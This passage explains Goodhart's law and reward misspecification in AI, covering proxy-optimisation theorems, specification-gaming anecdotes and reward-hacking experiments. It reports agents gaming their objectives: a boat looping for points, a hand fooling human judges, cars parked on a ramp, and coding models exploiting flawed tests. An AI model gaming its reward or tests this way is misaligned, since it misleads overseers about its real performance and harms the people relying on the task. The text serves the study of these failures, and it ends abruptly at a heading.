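Russell gave no proof, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) supply one for a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each. A robot is given a proxy objective that includes only *J* < *L* of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so a state of the world *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot raises the proxy as far as resources allow, by any route.

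If this process settles down, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something the proxy mentions, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. Russell said this often happens, and in the model it always does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the outcome may not be bad, depending on how much the person needs those attributes.

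### Food and water on one budget

Suppose an island has 20 million dollars to divide between food (*x*) and clean water (*y*), both measured in millions. The true value of a division is ln *x* + ln *y*. The logarithms give diminishing returns, since each doubling of a good's budget adds the same amount of value. They also make both goods essential, because the value falls without limit as either budget approaches zero. The islanders spend 2 million on food and 10 million on water, then put an AI in charge of the budget and have it maximise the proxy ln *x*, which leaves out water. Assume the AI spends the unused 8 million before it takes any money from water.

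| Food *x* | Water *y* | Proxy ln *x* | True value ln *x* + ln *y* | True value if it were *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 20 |
| 15 | 5 | 2.71 | 4.32 | 20 |
| 19 | 1 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 20 |
| 19.99 | 0.01 | 3.00 | −1.61 | 20 |

Everybody gains until *x* reaches 10. After that, each extra dollar for food comes out of water. An extra unit of food adds about 1/*x* to the true value and an extra unit of water adds about 1/*y*, so moving money from water to food lowers the true value once *x* passes 10. The islanders remain better off than they would have been without the AI until *y* falls below about 1.06, where *x* times *y* returns to its starting value of 20. These two points are the first two of the three thresholds described earlier. In the last step, the proxy rises by 0.05 and the true value falls by 4.55.

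Now suppose that the true value is *x* + *y*, as in the last column. The AI makes the same choices, and no value is lost. Food and water are still bought from the same budget, and the AI still reduces water to almost nothing, but water is no longer essential because a dollar's worth of food fully replaces a dollar's worth of water.

The disaster in the original example also depends on the other two assumptions. If a law reserves 2 million for water, the AI stops at a split of 18 million and 2 million, with a true value of 3.58, which is higher than at the start. If water has its own separate budget, the AI has no reason to take money from it.

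Optimisation can still do harm when the true value is linear. If the true value is *x* + 2*y*, it rises from 22 to 30 and then falls to 20, slightly below where it began. The damage is limited because water can't go below zero and each unit is worth only a fixed amount.

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, reached a similar view from a different puzzle. A robot is rewarded for standing on one of two squares, and it assigns a 50.1% probability to the left square and 49.9% to the right. Its best policy is to stay on the left for ever, which feels wrong but is reasonable if each turn on the correct square is worth the same as the last. With even slightly diminishing returns, the best policy is to visit both squares repeatedly. Armstrong thinks people fear Goodhart's law largely because they know their values have diminishing returns, so that a world with twice the friendship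 and no fun is worse than one with both. But his robot's objective includes both candidate goals, whereas the island AI's objective has no term for water, so adding information about diminishing returns to food would not keep anyone from going thirsty.

### The general condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem states exactly when leaving something out becomes arbitrarily costly. Write *U*(*s*) for the true value of a state. The condition is that for every level *u*, the set of states with

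*C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*

is compact. Loosely, this means that anybody who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches states that are either unaffordable or worse than *u*. The logarithmic island meets the condition. The *x* + *y* island doesn't, because if the floors were removed one could swap water for food for ever and stay at 20.

The theorem is that the condition holds if and only if, for any proxy, any attribute it omits and any level *u*, however low, full optimisation of the proxy eventually brings the true value down to *u* or below if that attribute's floor is low enough.

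Attributes that get harder to increase as they rise can have the same effect as diminishing returns. In the paper's example, a content recommendation system has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being). Their values are added together, but the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even split gives 5 of each and a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and a total of about 14.1.

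In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm in a given case, since the floor may be high enough to protect people, as the reserved 2 million did on the island. It is too strong because no value function with a worst possible level can satisfy it. Proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get, and Neth gives an example.

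His second objection matters for the argument about catastrophe. The island's losses are unlimited because the chosen function, a logarithm, has no lowest value, but the harm from thirst may have a limit. Without unlimited losses, the result is only that the robot reduces unmentioned attributes to their minimum levels. Whether that amounts to extinction depends on which attributes people forgot and how low those can go.

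### Two remedies and what they need

One remedy in the paper is to stop the AI from affecting anything the proxy omits. The island's AI would have to leave water at 10, so it would raise food to 10 and stop. In the model this always prevents harm, because the proxy and the true value rise together when everything else is held steady. But the gain can be small. An island that began with water at 18 and food at 1 would end at 18 and 2, far from the best division. The remedy also requires the AI to hold steady many attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard.

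The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Each proxy should mention the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resource. For the islanders, the proxy should mention food until *x* reaches 10, and then the person should switch the robot off.

A watchful person is not enough for this remedy to work. A sufficiently wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of water to gain a speck of food, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices things the proxy leaves out only to the extent that this increases the proxy. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in, and must not obstruct the person's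 changes. The person must see the whole state of the world and judge correctly what matters most, including things they were unable to write into the proxy. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state, but only under both sets of assumptions.

### Proxies that nobody could hack

Perhaps designers could avoid all this by choosing a proxy that is incomplete but harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated when such proxies exist. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *J* is the score that a policy earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

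*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement on the proxy but is a loss on the true objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen it omits is worth no more than either room it counts. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy can also be hackable if it ignores differences in value between rooms. Rewarding all three rooms equally is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen.

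Even the safe proxy is safe only if the robot makes all-or-nothing choices. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else averages 0.5 on both the two-room proxy and the true objective. One that cleans only the kitchen, every day, averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the robot's options include a policy and all slight variations on it, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true goal does or rate them all the same. A proxy with the same ranking is as hard to write down as the true goal, and one that rates all policies the same is useless for choosing between them.

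The reason is geometric. A policy's average score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If we picture policies as points on a map, each reward function rises steadily in one compass direction. If the proxy and the true goal rise in even slightly different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Preventing that step requires limiting the robot's policies so that the step isn't available. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because there is still room for such steps among them.

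Useful unhackable proxies do exist if the robot chooses from a finite list of policies that don't all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition about the line, correcting the original statement of this result. For example, two policies always lie on a line, and if one is better, a proxy that distinguishes them must either match the true goal's ranking or reverse it.

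The standard is demanding because a single reversed pair fails it, however small the loss and however unlikely the robot is to encounter those policies. Skalse and colleagues admit that it is arguably too strict, and write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change and get a low score for it. That makes the dishwashing proxy hackable, but in a way nobody needs to worry about.

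Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a looser definition. They call a proxy that is correlated with the true reward hackable only if fully optimising it does worse than some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour beforehand. Under this definition, some proxies can be proved not to be hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves this for its repaired proxies. With 2 million reserved for water, the island's food proxy would fail the strict test, because it ranks 15 and 5 above 10 and 10. It would pass the looser one, because it would still leave people better off than their original spending did. Almost every real proxy fails the strict test, so failing it is very weak evidence of danger.

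### How much a safe objective would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) include the agent's ability in the mathematics. They start by contrasting two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal could rearrange the whole world. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set somewhere between these two outcomes. "Catastrophic" therefore covers any result sufficiently worse than leaving the AI idle, a much broader category than human extinction.

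Their theorem concerns a fixed objective that judges only outcomes, in the hands of an agent that knows its environment and maximises that objective. To keep the result above the threshold, the objective must contain at least

(1/*p*) × *D*

bits of information about what people want. Here *p* is the best chance that a capable agent has of achieving any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Identifying one safe outcome is not enough, since it may turn out to be unattainable, so the objective must in effect list many fallbacks.

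The answer depends almost entirely on the inputs. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, suppose the threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary goal would yield about 0.01, and *p* is one in a million. Then *D* is about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, a small file of less than 300 kilobytes. For an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid, Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, in which case writing the list would be hopeless.

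The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because a group may be no easier to attain than a single outcome. Their argument is doubtful for broad groups. "The lights stay on and nobody is hurt" covers countless outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always achieve one of them.

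They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, there is some proxy and some low level of optimisation pressure at which the AI does better than if it were idle, however little information people can convey. They define pressure as the weight on the proxy score relative to the KL divergence from a default behaviour. The proof shows that a good setting exists but gives no method of finding it.

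### Reach, speed and the off switch

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot eventually pushes the proxy to its maximum, or raises it without limit if there is no maximum. They don't estimate how close any real system comes to this. Neth observes that their theorem doesn't show how quickly the damage would arrive.

The island example illustrates how little searching the harm may require. If every way of dividing the full budget is equally likely, a random division favours food over water half the time, so the harm begins after one bit of optimisation by the rarity measure. The result becomes worse than never optimising at about 4.2 bits. The plan in the last row of the table takes about 11 bits, and a person could find it in seconds. The AI does need control of the entire budget, which the model assumes it has. In reality an agent would have to take resources from people who are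 using them, so the theorem is better evidence about what happens after an AI has such control than about whether it could get it.

It is also unclear whether today's systems fit the description. Developers usually stop training early and deploy the model with fixed parameters. The deployed model is not explicitly maximising anything, though it might behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such a model is safe to future work.

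Whether anyone would notice is just as important. Real islanders would complain about the water long before its budget fell from 10 to 1.06. If the missing attribute were something like a community's well-being, which people often leave out of a proxy because they can't measure it, the islanders would have less warning, and the proxy would keep improving in the meantime.

Noticing also helps only if people can still act. In the version of the model with an off switch, the robot always stops when told to and can't affect anyone's ability to tell it to stop. If that ability were another attribute that the objective left out and that used shared resources, the robot would reduce it to its minimum, like the others.

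## A racing boat that goes in circles, and what happened as agents became more capable

These theorems assume that the robots optimise perfectly. Real agents are far weaker optimisers, but researchers have observed perverse instantiation in them for decades, most famously in a boat race.

In 2016 OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train agents on video games. In one of them, CoastRunners, most people try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

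The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course in the normal way. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game but saw it as an example of a general problem with easily measured proxies.

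For a human player, the score is a decent proxy for racing, since anyone who races along the route hits targets. But training rewarded the agent only for points. The only optimisation that we know of here came from training, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agent considered racing and decided against it. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped it going in circles.

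### Blind search finds loopholes too

Perverse instantiation does not require even reinforcement learning. It also occurs in digital evolution, where a computer copies candidate programs or designs, changes the copies at random, and keeps those that score best on a "fitness function" chosen by the researcher. This process has no foresight. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what it produces.

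Several examples involve GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and scores them by the tests they pass. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as in order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

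In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's memory and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as no stress on the plane or pilot.

Slowing a plane smoothly takes a well-tuned sequence of pressures, but a single huge number is enough to break the simulator. By the rarity measure, the cheat needed fewer bits of optimisation than the task, which would explain how quickly it was found. Lehman and colleagues think such cheats are common because a loophole is often easier to reach than the result the researcher wanted.

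*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of about 60 such examples from across AI research. In one, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. It needed no concept of a person or of deceiving one to learn this, because putting the hand there earned approval.

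Neither collection shows how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and researchers had little reason to submit experiments that went as planned. But a few well-documented cases are enough to show that weak optimisers can do it.

Nothing catastrophic followed, because the boat agent could only operate the controls of a boat in a game. It had learned nothing about the world outside the game, so it couldn't work out that people might switch it off, let alone prevent them. The researchers could also change the score and start again, though fixes like this didn't always work in other experiments. When one team used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model, got a result that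 broke a different physical law, and ended the collaboration, having lost only some time.

The limit on available actions is less secure than it sounds. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume an agent can't affect the specification of its own task. That assumption holds in a sealed simulator, but in the real world every specification is stored on a computer or in somebody's head, where an agent might affect it. GenProg deleted files, which shows that even a blind search can affect the specification if the simulator isn't fully sealed.

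### Nine flawed rewards

Testing what happens as agents improve requires holding the flawed objective fixed and varying the agent, which anecdotes don't do. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in four simulated settings in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In the first, the agent controls some of the cars on a highway. In the second, it tightens or relaxes social distancing during a COVID outbreak, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth it flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

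They wrote nine proxy rewards for these settings. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. They trained agents on each proxy and then scored them on the true reward, which was not used in training.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
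| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | No | No |
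| Diabetes | Rewards low health risk instead of low cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly once the agent's network passed a certain size, and the agent's behaviour became qualitatively different. Pan and colleagues call this abrupt change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. They also tried three other methods, each in one setting. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though its proxy is one of the four the table lists as harmless. Letting the cars choose their acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy score stayed about the same. Testing more of the population for COVID, which gave the agent better information, lowered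 the true reward slightly. The results for finer control and better information are not quite Goodhart's law, because neither showed a clear gain on the proxy.

"Capability" here means how wide a range of policies the agent could have ended up with, which neither the rarity measure nor KL divergence captures.

### One car on a ramp

In the clearest traffic case, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal is mainly short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

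To see why this is rewarded, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each has 3 kilometres to go, and the simulation ends after an hour.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 25 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 25 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 25 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Average journey time | 120 s | 267 s |

A stopped car can't go slower than zero, so it lowers the average speed, which is the proxy, by a fixed amount however long it waits. But its journey time, which counts towards the true goal, keeps growing. With these figures, blocking the ramp is worse for commuters on average once the car has waited about 520 seconds, and the proxy score doesn't reflect this.

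*Correlated Proxies* reports results from a rerun of the traffic setting, with a true reward based on total commute time. A policy that imitated human drivers scored about −2,280, and one trained directly on the true reward scored about −930. The policy trained on the proxy scored about −57,380, roughly 25 times as bad as ordinary driving. People would have been much better off without any optimisation.

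Average speed failed by the extremal mechanism, once training had moved the cars away from ordinary driving. In *Correlated Proxies*, speed and short commutes go together as long as the cars drive the way people do, since people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. Pan and colleagues did find a negative correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the merge, but they measured it across repeated runs of their agents. The merge was also their only case with a negative correlation, and in most of the others the true reward fell despite a strong positive one.

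Pan and colleagues' example of an acceptable policy for this proxy, one that avoided the trick, was a network with only a single hidden layer of four units. They judged seven of the 23 policies they labelled to be problematic. Parking is a simple plan, so the larger agents didn't need to be clever in any ordinary sense.

Two of the other failures are much less clear-cut. In the COVID setting, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because restrictions are unpopular when few people are visibly ill, but some people would call early restrictions good policy. In the diabetes setting, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took the viewpoint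 of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. *Correlated Proxies* uses a similar simulator, but there health is the true goal and the proxy puts saving money first. The table of nine proxies therefore records how often two objectives diverged rather than how often someone was harmed.

Riverraid went the other way. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, lived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints, so both scores rose. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it was perfectly safe.)

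### Why the true reward turns down

Nine proxies picked by hand can't show how common the pattern is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested for it in thousands of tiny artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. For each world they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies closer to or further from it.

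They controlled the pressure precisely. In one of their two methods, the agent gets a bonus for acting randomly, with weight *α*, and the pressure is λ = *e*^(−*α*). At λ close to 0 the agent acts at random, and at λ = 1 it is a maximiser. They rescaled each reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then measured

drop = (highest true reward at any λ) − (true reward at λ = 1)

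The drop was above zero in 19.3% of 30,400 runs, and it was usually small. In follow-up experiments it averaged roughly 3% or less of the distance between the worst policy and the best, including runs with no drop.

Their explanation extends the map from Skalse and colleagues' result, on which policies are points and each reward rises steadily in one direction. The available policies fill a region with straight edges, because an agent can spend only so much of its time in each situation. Suppose that the proxy rises due north and the true reward rises 60° east of north. An agent that starts in the middle and walks north gains 1 on the proxy and cos 60° = 0.5 on the true reward with every kilometre. Then it reaches an edge that runs from south-east to north-west. The only way to get further north is to slide along the edge to the north-west, and each kilometre now brings

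proxy: cos 45° ≈ +0.71
true reward: cos 105° ≈ −0.26

If the true reward had risen only 30° east of north, sliding along the same edge would have increased it by cos 75° ≈ 0.26. A better proxy can therefore still raise the true reward along edges where a worse one would lower it. Each new edge turns the path further from due north, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall the longer the agent keeps going.

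This leads to a rule for when to stop training. Designers choose *θ*, the largest angle by which they think the proxy's direction could be wrong, and stop when another kilometre would raise the proxy by less than sin *θ*. The agent stops at the edge if *θ* is 60° (a threshold of 0.87) but carries on if *θ* is 30° (a threshold of 0.5). As long as the true angle is no larger than *θ*, the rule provably prevents a drop, and it did so in every test.

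However, the rule gave up between 10% of the reward on average, in the random networks, and 44%, in grids with a cliff to fall off. It guards against the worst true reward that the angle allows, but in four runs out of five there was no drop to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. Designers also have to know *θ*, which means knowing roughly how far the proxy reward is from the true one.

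### Do more capable agents fail worse?

People tend to cite this research to show that perverse instantiation doesn't need a strong optimiser. They are right, since random copying and selection is about as weak as optimisation gets, and it found the empty list. But this mostly supports the premise that people specify goals imperfectly, which few critics of the argument for catastrophe deny.

The claim that failures grow more severe with capability matters more to the argument, and the evidence for it is mixed. Krakovna and colleagues reason that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole, while a poorer one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer meant. The ramp is a good example. But four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies showed no fall in true reward, and three of the four sudden shifts came from the traffic simulator. At full optimisation pressure, Karwowski and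 colleagues' agents literally maximised their proxy rewards, and most of them did no damage. Giving them more actions to choose from was associated with very slightly smaller drops in true reward, and the number of states made no clear difference. However, their rewards were random, and no failure in a 14 by 14 grid can be very severe.

Later results on language models partly show the opposite trend. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models trained on the same reward hacked it less. *SpecBench* (2026) found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores in stronger coding agents, though the problem did not disappear in either case.

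These findings are compatible with the ramp result. A traffic agent learns only from its score, so a larger network can only make it better at scoring. A more capable language model is also better at the task its designers had in mind, so it has less to gain from cheating. Experiments in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) fit this explanation. Models that had switched from hacking to honest solutions went back to hacking when honest solutions earned too little reward, and they did so sooner when the researchers capped how many correct answers could count in each training step. So capability seems to help when it makes the intended task easier at a faster rate than it makes the loophole easier. We expect hacking to return on tasks that are still too hard to do honestly.

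All these experiments also kept the agent's surroundings fixed. Even the largest neural network in the traffic experiments could only drive simulated cars, so the results show how much of the possible damage an agent does, but not what happens when more damage becomes possible.

### Sudden shifts

Pan and colleagues were most worried about how abruptly behaviour changed. If it changes without warning at some size, engineers who extrapolate from smaller agents will miss it. They tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each one's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector did poorly in at least one setting, where its chance of ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

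Researchers have since argued about whether such jumps are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the best-known doubt, from Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, which is that a language model's ability can seem to appear suddenly because the test gives credit only for exactly right answers, while a smoother measure of the same model improves steadily. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments on how models learn facts in which sharp transitions remained under a continuous measure.

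The criticism applies only weakly to the ramp example, because commute time is already a continuous measure and merging and parking are different behaviours. Still, Pan and colleagues had only a couple of dozen labelled policies for that proxy, so the change may be less sharp than it looks. The geometry of Karwowski and colleagues' worlds also suggests a gentler change, since the true reward turns from rising to falling at an edge but doesn't jump.

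Whether a shift comes without warning also depends on what people examine. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a capability may emerge suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed a model trained on programming tasks with flawed tests. Its score on those tests rose to 0.86, while its true score peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. About 60 training steps before the model began to cheat persistently, its answers to direct questions already showed that it could work out how to exploit the tests. Those answers gave a usable warning, but the researchers had planted the loopholes and knew what to ask about.

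It may be easier to repair a flawed reward than to predict how it will go wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses Pan and colleagues' settings as a benchmark. Its method uses judgements of whether the misbehaving agent or a safe reference policy did better to learn a correction to the flawed reward. The correction mostly lowers the reward for whatever the agent did wrong. This needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the comparisons came from a simulated judge, and the agent had to misbehave before its reward could be corrected, which is harmless when the cars on the ramp are simulated.

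## Choosing the highest-scoring answer out of many

Developers can optimise a language model's answers without training the model any further. The model writes *n* answers to a question, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. Researchers call this best-of-*n* sampling. The scorer is usually a reward model, a network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. It makes mistakes, so its score is a proxy:

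score = true value + error

Best-of-*n* is convenient for studying Goodhart's law because researchers can increase the optimisation pressure just by increasing *n*. By the formula given earlier, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, the KL divergence from the model's ordinary answers is 1.40 nats for the best of 10 and 5.91 nats for the best of 1,000. The search happens outside the model, which generates every answer in the same way.

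### Ordinary errors and enormous ones

When true value and error are independent and normal with the same spread, a high score is, on average, half value and half error, as in the regressional mechanism. If both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an answer could score 6 with a value of 3 and an error of 3, or with a value of 0 and an error of 6. The normal density falls exponentially with the square of the distance from the mean, so the first combination has a density proportional to *e*^(−9) and the second to *e*^(−18), which makes the first about 8,000 times as likely. Answers hardly ever reach a high score through error alone, so the expected true value keeps rising with *n*.

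Heavy-tailed errors reverse this comparison. If the density falls only as *e*^(−√*x*), a score of 100 made up of two fifties has a density proportional to *e*^(−14.1), while one made up of a hundred and a zero has a density proportional to *e*^(−10), which is about 60 times as high. Extreme scores then tend to come from one extreme component, which is nearly always the error if the error has a heavier tail than the value.

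A crude example with two scorers shows how this affects the chosen answer. One has the normal errors just described. The other scores most answers exactly right, but each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a random bonus of between a hundred and a million points, regardless of its quality.

| *n* | KL (nats) | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
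| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The scorer with rare huge errors is the better of the two when choosing from up to 100 answers. Among 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets the bonus, and among 10,000 it is practically certain. When that happens, the user gets an answer that is no better, on average, than the first one the model wrote. A developer who compared the two scorers at *n* = 100 would therefore choose the wrong one for *n* = 10,000.

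Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider all answers that score above a threshold and let the threshold rise, which is much like raising *n*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does, the expected true value approaches the average for unselected answers. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

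### Why a KL penalty may not help

When developers train a model to score highly on a reward model, they usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. They hope the reward model will be accurate enough as long as the new model behaves much like the old one. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, because some model then achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

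A model can raise its average score with little change in true value by making outputs with extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose that the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A model that instead produces them once in a hundred outputs raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the outputs are the same as before, so the average true value hardly changes. This doesn't work if errors are normally distributed, because an error of 1,000 standard deviations is so rare that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

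The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find one. If developers only weaken the penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence will both keep growing, which may still bring real improvement. They worry more about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target. Once a model produces a few outputs with huge errors, making those errors larger raises the score without increasing the KL divergence. Giving better answers would then raise the score less for the same KL divergence.

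A reward with an upper and lower limit would prevent this. But if the true value is itself heavy-tailed, limiting the reward introduces a new error. An agent that trades shares, for example, would have no incentive to account for its largest gains and losses.

Current reward models may not have the problem of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open models, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random strings of words were ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model overrates. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. This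 is decent evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but a search can cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

### How selective is too selective?

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between the score and the true value among only the top-scoring options. With independent normal errors, the correlation shrinks extremely slowly as the selection tightens. It can turn negative if the true value lies within a fixed range and the errors follow a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to reach the top group, and under a power law, errors that exceed a high threshold tend to do so by an amount proportional to the threshold. The poor options in the top group therefore tend to score higher than the good ones.

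For this kind of case they give a rule of thumb. If the score and the true value have an overall correlation of *ρ*, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

√(1/*ρ*² − 1)

A correlation of 0.9 allows someone to select roughly the top half of the options, which corresponds very roughly to choosing the best of 2. A correlation of 0.99 allows them to select the top 14%, or very roughly the best of 7. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

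These figures are alarming, since few real scorers come close to a correlation of 0.99. But the rule depends on the true value having a fixed upper limit. In another of their examples, the true value also follows a power law, with a thinner tail than the error's. Following the rule would have meant stopping at the top 1 in 256, but harm began only at about the top 1 in 4 million. How selective someone can safely be therefore depends on how much better than average the best options are, which a developer with an imperfect scorer usually doesn't know.

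### Errors that depend on quality

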